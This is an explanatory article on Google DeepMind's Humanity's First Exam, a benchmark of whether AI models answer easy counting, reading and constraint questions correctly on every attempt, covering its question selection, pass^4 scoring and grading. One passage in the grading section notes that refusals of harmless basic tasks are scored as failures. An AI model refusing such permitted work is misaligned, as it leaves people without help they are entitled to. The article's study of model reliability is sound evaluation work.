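# Humanity's First Exam: Google DeepMind's test of whether AI models answer easy questions correctly every time

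## What is Humanity's First Exam, and why was it made?

Humanity's First Exam (HFE) is a test of how consistently AI models answer easy questions. Google DeepMind released it on 24 November 2026 on Kaggle, Google's website for data-science competitions. The test has 544 questions, some in plain text and some about a picture. They come in families of four, each made up of an original question and three close variants. A model scores on a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts. Of the 18 models in the first round, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, scoring on just over 92% of the families, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

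Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, describe the test and its first results. Oran Kelly, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote the paper with five others from the same laboratory, two from Google Cloud and one from Google Research. Kelly (2026), in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, announced the release on Google's blog, along with a public contest to find everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, pointed out that the name is a deliberate contrast with Humanity's Last Exam, an earlier test of expert knowledge.

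The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "reliability floor". Kelly and colleagues use "reliability" to mean whether a model consistently produces correct output, not server uptime. A chatbot that never goes offline is still unreliable in this sense if it miscounts the same four objects every tenth time.

### Two of the questions

The paper prints two questions from the public part of the test. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The answer is 4. The other shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word, in order, separated by semicolons. The answer is green; yellow; white; blue; blue.

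Both questions require knowledge only of counting, the alphabet and the names of colors, but each takes several steps. For the mugs, a model has to separate the front of the picture from the back, find the mugs there, check each one for steam and count only those without it. For the sign, it has to read five words, find the third letter of each, name the color and keep the order. A mistake at any step makes the answer wrong. Kelly and colleagues write that people find both questions straightforward, but that multiple models from different companies fail them.

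### Why a model's answers vary

HFE tests large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A language model takes in text and calculates how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next. *Jagged Intelligence*, a 2026 Yale Review essay on the limits of these systems, gives the example of an unfinished sentence about a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he... Here "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. The model picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The user's initial input is called the prompt. Multimodal models accept pictures as well as text in the prompt, and Rojas reports that 316 of HFE's 544 prompts contain a picture.

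Chance comes in when the program picks the word. Chatbots usually draw it at random, with more probable words more likely to come up, rather than always taking the most probable one. Suppose a model, given the picture of the mugs, assigns a probability of 95% to the answer "4" and 5% to wrong numbers. On average, nineteen in twenty users who send that model the same prompt will get the right answer and one will not. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and they draw each word of it at random too. One attempt (researchers call it a rollout) can miscount an object early on and carry the mistake through to the end, while the next attempt gets it right.

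Always taking the most probable word would remove most of this variation, but not the errors. If a model rates "5" as the most probable number of mugs, it will answer "5" to everybody.

A model's answer can also depend on wording, because changing a prompt changes the probabilities of everything that follows, even where a person would see no meaningful difference. The Yale Review describes a study in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and the added detail is that five of Sunday's kiwis are a little small. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190. Several models did much worse on problems with such additions than on the originals. HFE therefore repeats each prompt to find errors that come and go by chance, and also includes variants to find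 errors that depend on how a question is presented.

### The jagged frontier

Researchers had named this unevenness well before HFE. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) described a "frontier" between the tasks that AI does well and those it does not. They called it jagged because tasks that look equally difficult to a person can lie on opposite sides of it.

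Their evidence came from an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Some worked unaided and others had GPT-4, the most capable model in spring 2023. On 18 realistic product-development tasks inside the frontier, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks on average, finished them 25.1% faster and produced work of markedly higher quality. On a business problem chosen to fall outside the frontier, which involved analyzing figures and interviews, the consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it. GPT-4 is long out of date and the frontier has moved a great deal since, but the experiment still shows the danger of not knowing where the frontier is. The same assistant improved people's work on some tasks and damaged it on another, and they couldn't tell from the tasks which would happen.

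Kaggle used the phrase "jagged intelligence" in its announcement of HFE. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, credits the phrase to Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers. Karpathy used it in a social media post on 25 July 2024 about models that could solve complex mathematics problems but got it wrong when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reports that Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 study, pointed Karpathy to the study within minutes, and Karpathy replied that he had perhaps come across it before. O'Toole thinks the study probably inspired the phrase.

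Karpathy's version made the contrast starker. The consultants' study compared tasks that seemed similarly difficult, whereas Karpathy set very hard tasks beside trivial ones, as Kelly and colleagues do. One of their hard examples is the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In 2026, OpenAI published AI-assisted results on this problem, with a computer-checked proof. Yet current models can still miscount the mugs in a picture.

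This combination would be very strange in a person, because people who are good at one thing are often good at similar things. The Yale Review argues that this does not hold for AI. If so, a model's record in research mathematics is poor evidence of how well it counts, and its counting has to be tested directly.

The image of a frontier divides tasks into those a model can do and those it can't, which leaves out questions that a model answers correctly on, say, three attempts out of four. Kelly and colleagues focus on these cases. They call a model inconsistent if it succeeds on many attempts at a task but not all, or if it solves one task every time but fails a very closely related one.

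### The ceiling and the floor

A benchmark is a set of test questions that researchers give to different models to compare them. Companies almost always publish benchmark scores when they release a new model. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, its scores no longer show which is better, and researchers write a harder one. Humanity's Last Exam was written for this reason. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) justified it, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, by noting that models had passed 90% on popular tests.

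Kelly and colleagues distinguish a model's capability ceiling, the hardest thing it can do at least once, from its reliability floor, how consistently it gets easy things right. They argue that by asking ever harder questions, researchers have measured the ceiling and neglected the floor. The usual scoring methods also favor the ceiling. One common method gives a model several attempts at each question and counts the question as solved if any attempt succeeds, no matter how many others fail.

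Two models can get the same share of answers right with one attempt at each question, yet differ in how predictable their errors are. Suppose models A and B both score 97% on a hundred easy questions. Model A always fails the same three questions and no others, while Model B has about a 3% chance of failing any given question. A user can learn to avoid giving Model A those three questions, but can't predict where Model B will fail. If the tester asks every question four times and counts only those answered correctly every time, Model A still scores 97%, but Model B drops to about 89% (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885).

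HFE's results suggest that this problem occurs in practice. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, and all of them scored lower when every attempt had to be correct.

Kelly and colleagues say the last few percent on questions this simple matter partly because inconsistent models leave people confused and frustrated about where the technology is worth using. They also point to automated workflows, urgent tasks and critical tasks, where people can use a model only if they are highly confident that it will finish the job without failing, and a near-perfect score does not justify that confidence.

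This part of the case is persuasive, but the paper's account of causes is less so. It describes failures on elementary tasks as "a byproduct of modern evaluation design". Benchmark design can explain why so few people measured these failures, and perhaps why developers, who compete on benchmark scores, put their effort elsewhere, but not why a model miscounts mugs in the first place. The Yale Review quotes a different explanation from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" for a fundamental reason. If Sutskever is right, a test like HFE will expose the problem without doing much to fix it. Exposing the problem would still be a reason to run the test, but there would be less reason to expect models' worst-case performance to improve once companies start to track it.

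HFE's first round included leading current models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and none of them had a perfect score. That is evidence against dismissing the whole subject, as some people would, on the grounds that silly mistakes come from old or free models. Karpathy made a version of this point in 2026. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, he distinguishes between people who formed their opinion of AI using the free version of ChatGPT and people who use the latest models with capable software around them. His distinction is a fair warning about anecdotes, but it doesn't explain the HFE results.

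HFE is also not the first attempt to measure jaggedness with easy questions. *Jagged Intelligence*, a 2025 article by AI researchers at the software company Salesforce, introduced a public benchmark of simple reasoning tasks that high-school students can solve. Kelly and colleagues cite several earlier benchmarks that check whether a model answers correctly run after run, and several others that check whether it still answers correctly when a question is varied. They say that, as far as they know, no leading benchmark had done both at once on basic tasks in text and pictures. Doing both helps answer a central question of the paper, which is whether models fail easy tasks because they lack the ability or because they have it but don't use it every time.

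The authors also limited the test to single-turn tasks, in which a model receives one prompt and gives one answer. Many products now combine a model with search, code and other tools that can catch its errors or introduce new errors, and the authors wanted to measure the model alone.

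## How were the questions chosen?

When a company releases a leading model, people post its silliest errors on X and Reddit. Kelly and colleagues started by collecting widely shared posts of this kind, which showed errors in five broad areas: logical reasoning, visual perception, basic arithmetic and counting, keeping to constraints (such as "don't use the letter e"), and questions with a false premise (such as "Why is the Moon bigger than the Earth?"). A good answer to a question with a false premise points out the untrue assumption.

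Google DeepMind left out requests to generate images because it wanted text answers that a grader could mark objectively. A grader can check whether a model counted the mugs in a photograph correctly, but two graders might disagree about whether a drawing of four mugs is good enough.

Viral posts are a skewed sample of what chatbots do, because people share mistakes that are funny or alarming and rarely share correct answers. The posts can show what kinds of mistakes models make, but not how often they make them.

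### From five areas to 23 skills

To explore the five areas, the authors assembled a pilot set of 500 prompts from social media, public lists of AI failures and elementary-level reasoning exams. They found that the areas were too broad, because a single prompt often mixed several skills. For example, a prompt might show a photograph of a shop shelf and ask for the total cost of the three cheapest items. A model that gets it wrong may have misread a price tag, chosen the wrong items or added badly, and there is no way to tell which from the wrong total alone. The authors therefore labeled each pilot prompt with the abilities it required and grouped similar prompts together. This gave them 23 subcategories, each meant to cover one skill.

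Six of the 23 are below, with the number of families that each has in the finished test.

| Subcategory | What its questions test | Input | Broader group | Families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic and Symbolic Execution | Handling symbols strictly by rule and ignoring what they mean | Text | Math & Algorithmic | 8 |
| Analogical Reasoning | Abstract relationships (A is to B as C is to D) | Text, or text and image | Reasoning & Language | 0 |
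| Causal and Counterfactual Reasoning | Cause and effect, and hypothetical situations | Text, or text and image | Reasoning & Language | 2 |
| Commonsense and Physical Reasoning | Basic physics, gravity, and the fact that hidden objects still exist | Text, or text and image | Reasoning & Language | 4 |
| Constraint Satisfaction | Strict instructions about format or about what to leave out | Text | Math & Algorithmic | 13 |
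| General Arithmetic and Calculation | Whole-number math, money and simple addition | Text | Math & Algorithmic | 3 |

The two sample questions described earlier come from elsewhere in the test. The paper labels the one about steaming mugs Object Counting and the one about the neon sign Color Identification.

Constraint Satisfaction is the largest of these six. Kelly and colleagues say its instructions require a model to suppress its natural output. For example, a user might ask for a sentence about snow without the words "white" or "cold", which are two of the most likely words. Algorithmic and Symbolic Execution involves a similar conflict. A prompt of this type might define "up" as left and "down" as right, then list moves on a grid. The model has to apply these definitions and ignore the words' normal meanings, which is difficult because it learned from text that uses the normal meanings.

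### What a question had to satisfy

The authors wrote new questions for each subcategory, rather than reusing the viral ones, so that no model could have seen the questions before. The question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, for example, has been public since at least 2024, and companies train their models on huge amounts of public text. A model that gets it right today may have learned the answer to that one question without getting better at comparing decimals.

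Each new question was a candidate to become a seed prompt, the original question in a family of four. To qualify, it had to test only one skill, cause at least one error in a trial with five models, and pass a review for three qualities that the authors call Simplicity, Relatability and Shock Value.

Each question is meant to test one skill so that a wrong answer shows which skill failed. The published examples only partly achieve this. The Color Identification question also requires reading, and a model that misreads a word on the neon sign will probably fail it even if it identifies every color correctly. The subcategories are therefore a rough guide to what went wrong, though a much better one than the original five areas.

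For the trial, the authors gave each candidate question four times to each of five models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. They kept a question if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong and dropped it otherwise. They did this in May and June 2026, about half a year before the release, and most of the leading models in HFE's first round are newer than these five.

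The panel also mixed strong models such as Pro and Opus with cheaper, less capable ones such as Flash-Lite and Sonnet. A question could qualify because Flash-Lite got it wrong once, even if the other four models never did. So a qualifying question was not necessarily difficult for the best models of the time, let alone for their successors.

To pass the review, a question needed a yes for each of Simplicity, Relatability and Shock Value. Simplicity means that the task and the mistake are easy to explain. Relatability means that people can easily solve the question with common sense or by looking, without special knowledge. Shock Value means that a leading model's failure would seem absurd, given what people believe the model can do. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers would get a yes for Simplicity because the task is easy to explain, but it would fail the other two because most people could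 not do it easily and few would be shocked by a model's mistake.

Kelly and colleagues call these the virality criteria, an accurate name because they select questions whose failures would make a good social media post. Shock Value in particular has little to do with how much harm a mistake causes. A chatbot that leaves one item out of a long packing list could spoil somebody's trip, but the mistake would not astonish anyone. Miscounting a row of mugs is more surprising and usually matters less. The criteria suit a test meant to show the public how uneven AI models are, but they give no priority to the easy tasks people most depend on.

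### From 321 seeds to 136 families

321 seeds met the requirements. The finished test has 136 families with one seed each, so 185 seeds, or 58%, were dropped later. One of the later checks tested the seeds on people. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that at least three out of four human raters correctly answered each seed in the final set. This fits the paper's stated target of elementary tasks that a majority of people, though not necessarily everyone, can complete.

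HFE covers 20 of the 23 subcategories because the other three, including Analogical Reasoning, ended up with no families. Analogy questions may well do badly when checked with people, because they often have more than one defensible answer. If a question asks what belongs in a nest as a dog belongs in a kennel, the expected answer is probably "bird", but "wasp" also fits, and a rater who wrote it would be marked wrong.

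The human check also helps keep out questions whose official answer is wrong. Requiring at least one failure in the trial tends to let such questions in. If the answer key gave 5 mugs for a picture with 4, every model that counted correctly would appear to fail, and the question would meet the requirement. Joshua Vendrow, Edward Vendrow and colleagues found in *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* that errors in the answer keys of existing benchmarks were so widespread that they hid real failures by the models. For a question with a wrong key to enter HFE, at least three of the four raters would have had to give the same wrong answer.

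According to Faisal, the three variants of each seed change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the underlying logic. A variant of the question about mugs could show a different table with six mugs without steam, or ask about candles without a flame. These changes catch a model that gets the original right for a bad reason. For example, a model that answers "4" whenever a picture shows a handful of objects would get the original right but miss the variant with six mugs.

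In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea to test how well models follow instructions. Leading models had come close to the maximum score on IFEval, a standard benchmark for this skill. But users vary their phrasing, the context they give and the way they set up a task, so a high score on one fixed set of prompts may not carry over to everyday use. The researchers tested models on "cousin prompts", which make similar requests with subtle differences, and proposed a measure of how consistently a model handles them, called reliable@k. The variants in HFE apply the same principle to a wider range of skills, including skills that involve pictures.

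A variant can be harder than its seed, though. A new picture may have more objects, or objects that partly hide each other, and rewriting a sentence can make it ambiguous. Faisal describes the check with human raters as a check on the seeds. If a model gets the seed right but fails a variant, it may be inconsistent, or the variant may be more difficult. Repeated attempts show which is the case, because a model that gets the harder variant right three times out of four has the ability but doesn't always use it.

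### The mix of text and pictures

Most prompts in the finished test include a picture. Rojas reports 316 prompts with a picture, in 79 families, and 228 with text only, in 57 families. Each family counts once toward a model's score, so the picture families make up 58% of it. Somebody who uses a chatbot only for text would learn more from a model's results on the text families than from its total score.

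The text families are also spread unevenly across subcategories. Constraint Satisfaction has 13 of the 57, Algorithmic and Symbolic Execution has 8, and General Arithmetic has only 3. The number of families in a subcategory depends on how many questions the authors wrote for it, how many of those caused an error in the trial and how many passed the later checks, not on how often people ask such questions. Somebody who mostly wants help with household sums gets very little information from the total score, because arithmetic accounts for about 2% of it.

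### Why the scores are not an ordinary error rate

A test made from questions that models have failed cannot show how often models fail ordinary questions. If models always get 900 of 1,000 easy questions right, and each answer to the other 100 has a 10% chance of being wrong, the overall error rate is 1%. Suppose a tester puts these questions through a trial like HFE's, with 20 answers each, and drops every question without an error. This removes all 900 reliable questions but keeps about 88 of the other 100, since the chance of at least one error in 20 answers is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. When the tester runs the same models on the remaining questions, the error rate is 10%, which is correct for those questions but ten times the rate for the original 1,000.

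HFE's own distortion could be larger or smaller than this. Calculating it would require knowing how many candidate questions the panel answered perfectly. The candidates would also have to resemble what people ask in everyday use, and questions modeled on viral mistakes don't.

Rojas misreads the result when he writes that roughly one in thirteen easy questions still trips up the best model on repeated tries, which he relates to people who use a chatbot to check a tax calculation. His figure comes from the 7.6% of families on which GPT-6.2 Astra made at least one error in 16 answers. It does not describe single questions, and the families come from seeds that at least one model had already answered incorrectly in the trial. Faisal reports that Astra answered 97.8% of the prompts correctly on single attempts, which is about one error in 45 answers even on this selection. Rojas does warn that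 easy questions are a narrow slice of what people ask chatbots, and that a high score is little evidence of how a model will do on messy research questions or long coding tasks. Because of how they were selected, HFE's questions are also unrepresentative of easy questions.

Kelly and colleagues set this requirement to filter out "already-saturated" tasks, meaning those that models already get right every time. This makes sense for comparing models and for looking for a reliability floor. HFE's scores can support the claim that leading models still have weak spots on easy tasks, and can help rank models by how many they have. But because the filter removes tasks that models always get right, the scores cannot support a claim about how often a chatbot will get an easy question wrong in normal use.

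Vendrow and colleagues blame the shortage of reliability tests on researchers' habit of discarding a benchmark once models do well on it. HFE shares their concern about neglected easy tasks, yet it discarded individual easy questions because models did well on them. Vendrow and colleagues instead proposed "platinum benchmarks", sets of questions that researchers curate carefully to remove wrong answer keys and ambiguity, so that any remaining errors are more likely to be the model's own. A tester who cleans a set of questions this way can keep the ones that models usually get right. The resulting error rate is lower, but it is a fairer estimate for questions of that kind.

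Humanity's First Exam (HFE) removed a question only if every model in the panel answered it correctly every time. Humanity's Last Exam had a much stricter filter. According to Texas A&M University (2026), its makers removed a question if any of the leading models they tried could answer it. HFE's rule allows high scores, and the best models did get nearly all individual answers right. Their remaining errors are still informative, because HFE chose its seeds using models from the first half of 2026, and newer models could have made no errors.

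The variants reduce the problem a little. Kelly and colleagues required at least one error on the seeds, and variants make up three quarters of the prompts. Each variant is similar to a question that some model failed, so it is not a random easy question. But if the panel's error on a seed was a fluke, there is no particular reason to expect the same error on its variants.

### Could the panel have tilted the ranking?

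The panel had two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so it may have picked up more of the weaknesses peculiar to Google's and Anthropic's models. That would make the finished test slightly harder for models from those two companies. This is an inference from the panel's makeup, and no one has measured the effect.

Suppose every OpenAI model gets one type of question wrong one time in ten, and no other company's models ever get it wrong. In the trial, only GPT-5.5 could fail such a question, and it had four attempts, so the chance of at least one error was 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Suppose also that Google's models have an equal weakness on another type of question. Two Google models had eight attempts between them, so the chance was 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If the authors wrote equally many questions of both types, the test would contain about five questions that Google's models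 can fail for every three that OpenAI's can. Including Flash-Lite and Sonnet could add to the imbalance, because weaker models make more errors and OpenAI had no cheaper model on the panel.

The effect depends on how much companies' models differ in their mistakes. If the same questions are difficult for all models, it doesn't matter whose models a tester uses to find them. Models from several companies fail the two sample questions, which is some evidence that the same questions are difficult for all models.

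Rojas reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, came first and second and that Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third. The ranking could look like this because the panel favored OpenAI or because OpenAI's models were more consistent. The panel's makeup cannot explain all the differences in scores. Google and Anthropic had two models each on the panel, yet Faisal gives scores of 80.5% for Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, and 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

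A bias in the choice of questions would matter most among the top models, because their scores are so close. In Faisal's figures for single attempts, Astra scored 97.8%, Sol 97.3% and Neon 96.8%. A modest surplus of questions that are harder for one company's models could change that order. Any such surplus would have worked against Google, so the makeup of the panel gives no reason to suspect that DeepMind designed the test to favor its own models.

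Kelly and colleagues say the trial was meant to remove questions that models always get right, but that doesn't address the balance between companies. DeepMind could use data from the trial to check whether it favoured some companies. It could recalculate the scores using only families in which at least one of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 got the seed wrong, so that each company had one strong model on the panel. If the ranking stayed the same, the objection would be much weaker. Outsiders can't do this for the whole test, because DeepMind has published only 112 of the 544 prompts.

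## How is "right every time" turned into a score?

The simplest way to score a model is to ask each question once and report the share of correct answers, which researchers call pass@1. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, its pass@1 on that question is 90%. Its pass@1 on the whole test is the average over all the questions.

With several attempts at each prompt, a tester can count in two opposite ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass^k, read as "pass hat k", is the chance that all k attempts are correct. If every attempt at a prompt has the same chance p of success, regardless of how the other attempts went, then:

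- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- pass^k = pᵏ

For a prompt with p = 0.9 and four attempts, pass@4 is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%, and pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%. With p = 0.5, they are 93.75% and 6.25%. The two scores are equal only when the model always gets the prompt right or never does. Otherwise, as the number of attempts grows, pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k approaches zero. A benchmark's score is again the average over its prompts.

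Pass@k suits tasks where somebody can easily check the answers. Kelly and colleagues trace it to a 2021 paper on models that write code. A programmer can have a model write ten versions of a program, run them all through automatic tests and keep the one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work where this isn't possible. In that benchmark, a model acts as a customer service agent for a shop or an airline, while another model plays the customer. An airline can't rebook a passenger's flight ten times and keep the version that came out right, so the paper argues that this work needs "reliability and consistency". The same is true of most easy questions. Somebody who asks a chatbot how many mugs are in a picture usually can't tell which of four answers is right without counting the mugs.

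### Six attempts, scored as four

Nobody can observe p directly. Kelly and colleagues gave each prompt to each model six times and counted the correct answers, c. To get a four-attempt score from six attempts, imagine writing the six answers on cards and drawing four cards without putting any back. There are C(6,4) = 15 ways to choose four cards from six, and C(c,4) of them contain only correct answers. The estimates are therefore:

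- pass^4 = C(c,4) / C(6,4)
- pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − c,4) / C(6,4)

Yao and colleagues gave the same formulas for any number of attempts. With six attempts there are only seven possible results for a prompt.

| Correct answers out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/15 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 14/15 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
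| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single wrong answer brings pass^4 down to 1/3 because ten of the 15 possible draws include it.

The card-drawing formula gives the correct pass^4 on average, while raising the observed share of correct answers to the fourth power gives a score that is too high on average. For a prompt with p = 0.9, the true pass^4 is 65.6%. Such a prompt gets six correct answers out of six 53.1% of the time, five 35.4% of the time and four 9.8% of the time. The formula gives these results scores of 1, 1/3 and 1/15, so its average is 0.531 + 0.354/3 + 0.098/15 = 0.656. The simpler method, which gives (5/6)⁴, or 48%, for five out of six, would average about 72%.

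Each prompt could instead be tried four times and scored 1 if every answer is correct and 0 otherwise. That score would also be right on average, but it would depend more on luck because it could only be 0 or 1. For the prompt with p = 0.9, the two extra attempts cut the standard deviation of the score from about 0.48 to 0.38.

### From prompts to families

Family pass^4, HFE's main score, is the product of the pass^4 scores of a family's four prompts. If a model answers the seed and two of the variants correctly six times out of six, and the third variant five times, the family scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/3, so one wrong answer out of 24 removes two thirds of the credit. A second wrong answer, on a different prompt, would reduce the score to 1/9. Three wrong answers on one prompt reduce it to 0, however well the model does on the other prompts. The model's overall score is the average over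 the 136 families.

A model gives 24 answers per family, and its score for that family is the chance that 16 of them, drawn at random with four from each prompt, would all be correct. This means a model can earn partial credit for a family. Faisal describes the idea behind the score more simply, writing that a model earns credit for a family only if all 16 answers are correct.

For family pass@4, the authors multiply the four prompts' chances of failing all four attempts and subtract the result from 1:

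- family pass@4 = 1 − (1 − pass@4 of prompt 1) × … × (1 − pass@4 of prompt 4)

This requires only one success in 16 attempts across the whole family, so a model that always solves the seed and always fails all three variants gets 100%. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that guessed at random would score 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or 99%. HFE's sample questions are harder to guess than that, but a model with a 30% chance of answering each prompt correctly would still score 99.7%.

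The Family Reliability Gap is family pass@4 minus family pass^4. All 18 models scored at least 98.5% on family pass@4, so the gap is close to 100 minus the main score and adds almost no information. Kelly and colleagues describe the gap as how often a model that can solve a family fails to do so reliably, but solving one prompt out of four is a generous standard for being able to solve a family. They also use the near-perfect family pass@4 scores to argue that lack of ability is rarely why leading models fail easy tasks. The scores are weak evidence for this because a model could get close to the maximum by guessing. Pass@4 for single prompts is better evidence, but at 97% to 98% for the five best models, it still leaves 2% or 3% of the prompts almost entirely unsolved.

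### The same pass@1 can give very different strict scores

GPT-6.2 Astra had a pass@1 of 97.8%. If each of its answers independently had a 2.2% chance of being wrong, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. Its actual family pass^4 was 92.4%.

The difference arises because errors are not spread evenly. A model that averages 90% across two prompts might have a 90% chance on each, which gives an average pass^4 of 65.6%. If it instead has a 100% chance on one and 80% on the other, its pass^4 scores are 100% and 41%, which average 70.5%. A model like Model A, which always fails the same questions and no others, has a pass^4 equal to its pass@1. For k above 1, the average of pᵏ is higher than the average of p raised to the power k whenever p differs between prompts (Jensen's inequality). Once a model has failed a prompt three times, further failures on that prompt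 do not lower its pass^4 any further.

Astra got 73 of its 3,264 answers wrong. With the same pass@1, its score would have been 64% if each error had fallen in a different family, and 97% if the errors had filled three families completely, with one error left over.

Only one combination of results fits Astra's published percentages after rounding. Astra solved 530 prompts on all six attempts, two on five of the six, one on only one, and 11 on none. The 12 prompts that it failed always or nearly always are in nine families, which score 0. The two prompts that it failed once are in two other families, which score 1/3 each. The remaining 125 families score 1, so the overall score is (125 + 2/3) / 136, or 92.4%. Astra's scores for groups of subcategories also fit this breakdown.

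So Astra's errors cluster on particular prompts, and much less in particular families. If its failures on different prompts had been independent, its expected family pass^4 would have been its single-prompt pass^4 of 97.5% raised to the fourth power, or about 90%. Clustering on prompts therefore accounts for the rise from 70% to 90%, and clustering within families for only the last two points. Kelly and colleagues found that the 12 best models' family scores were only 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than they would be if failures on different prompts were independent.

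Astra's Family Reliability Gap is 7.6 points, mostly because the ceiling requires only one success per family. If the ceiling required at least one success on every prompt, it would be 93% or 94% and the gap would be between 1 and 1.5 points. Astra's results hardly vary from one attempt to the next. Almost all of its inconsistency is between related questions, where it fails one every time and solves its near-copies every time. Other models vary more between attempts. Averaged across models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and half from prompts with mixed results.

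### Margins of error

Astra's score of 92.4% has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 4.3 points. The interval estimates how much the score would have changed if Humanity's First Exam had used 136 other families written in the same way.

The authors calculated the 95% interval with a method called the bootstrap. A program drew 136 families at random from the test's 136, returning each to the pool after drawing it, so some families could come up more than once and others not at all. It then computed the model's score on this new set. Rojas reports that the program did this 10,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95% of those scores, leaving out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

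The program draws whole families because a model's results on the four prompts in a family are related. For example, a model that can't read colored letters may fail several prompts in a family about them. Drawing single prompts would ignore this and make the intervals too narrow. It would also break up the families, so the program couldn't compute a family score.

For the 12 best models, Kelly and colleagues put the correlation within families at 0.09 to 0.20. A value of 0 would mean that results in the same family are no more alike than results in different families, and 1 would mean that they are always the same. The interval for pass@1 is therefore roughly 13% to 26% wider than it would be for 544 unrelated prompts, by the standard formula for samples in groups of four, √(1 + 3 × correlation). This modest correction is consistent with errors clustering on individual prompts more than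 within families.

The bootstrap doesn't work for family pass@4 because a model that scores 100% on all 136 families also scores 100% in every redrawn set, so its interval would have no width. Humanity's First Exam instead uses the Wilson interval formula, which gives such a model a range of 97.3% to 100%.

None of these intervals accounts for grading mistakes or for how the authors selected the questions. Each interval also covers only one model's score. Because all the models answered the same families, an unusually hard set would lower all their scores together, so one model can be reliably better than another even if their intervals overlap. The authors could check this by redrawing families and computing the difference between two models' scores each time, but the paper gives no intervals for differences.

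### How the test was run and graded

Each model received each prompt on its own, with no worked examples and no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message). The models could not search the web or run code. Kelly and colleagues sent the pictures uncropped and left the randomness settings at each company's default. The main results use the highest reasoning effort tested for each model.

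Default settings are a sensible choice because most developers get them when they connect a model to their own software. Chatbot apps add a system prompt and often tools, and a model that can run code can count the letters in a sentence with a single line. A model may therefore score lower on HFE than it would in an app, at least on text questions.

An attempt that ended without an answer counted as a failure, even if a company's safety filter blocked the reply or the reply hit the length limit before the model had finished. The authors argue that refusals should count because a model should not refuse harmless, basic tasks. The rule also covers technical errors in the test setup, which are not the model's fault, but these affected only 5 of the 58,752 attempts by the 18 models. If all the attempts without an answer had counted as correct, the only change in the ranking would have been that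 three pairs of neighboring models swapped places.

Another language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the responses. It received the question, the tested model's final response without its reasoning, and a reference answer, and replied "Yes" or "No". Its instructions were to accept equivalent answers, such as "ten" for 10 or 180 minutes for 3 hours. Some prompts have a rubric instead of a single correct answer, and the response has to meet every condition in the rubric. For example, a rubric might require exactly ten words.

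To check the grading, the authors used a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, to review the failures. There were 1,492 cases in which one of the 18 models gave at least one wrong answer to a prompt, and Fable reviewed one wrong answer from each. It classified about 3% as possibly correct or defensible, when cases are weighted by their number of wrong answers. That is about 0.3% of all attempts. If that 3% held for Astra, it would apply to about two of its 73 wrong answers, and regrading those as correct could raise its score by at most one point.

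That is reassuring about correct answers marked wrong, but the review could not find wrong answers marked correct, because Fable read only the failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also unreliable on this test, with a family pass^4 of 43.6% in the paper's appendix. This hardly matters for most prompts, since comparing "four" with a reference answer of 4 is much easier than counting the mugs. But to apply a rubric that requires ten words, the grader has to count the words itself, and it can miscount just as the models it grades do. The authors set it to give its most probable verdict every time, which makes its verdicts consistent but not necessarily correct.

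Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that a single Google grader could favor Google's models. A second grader from another company, marking a sample of all the answers rather than only the failures, would address both problems.

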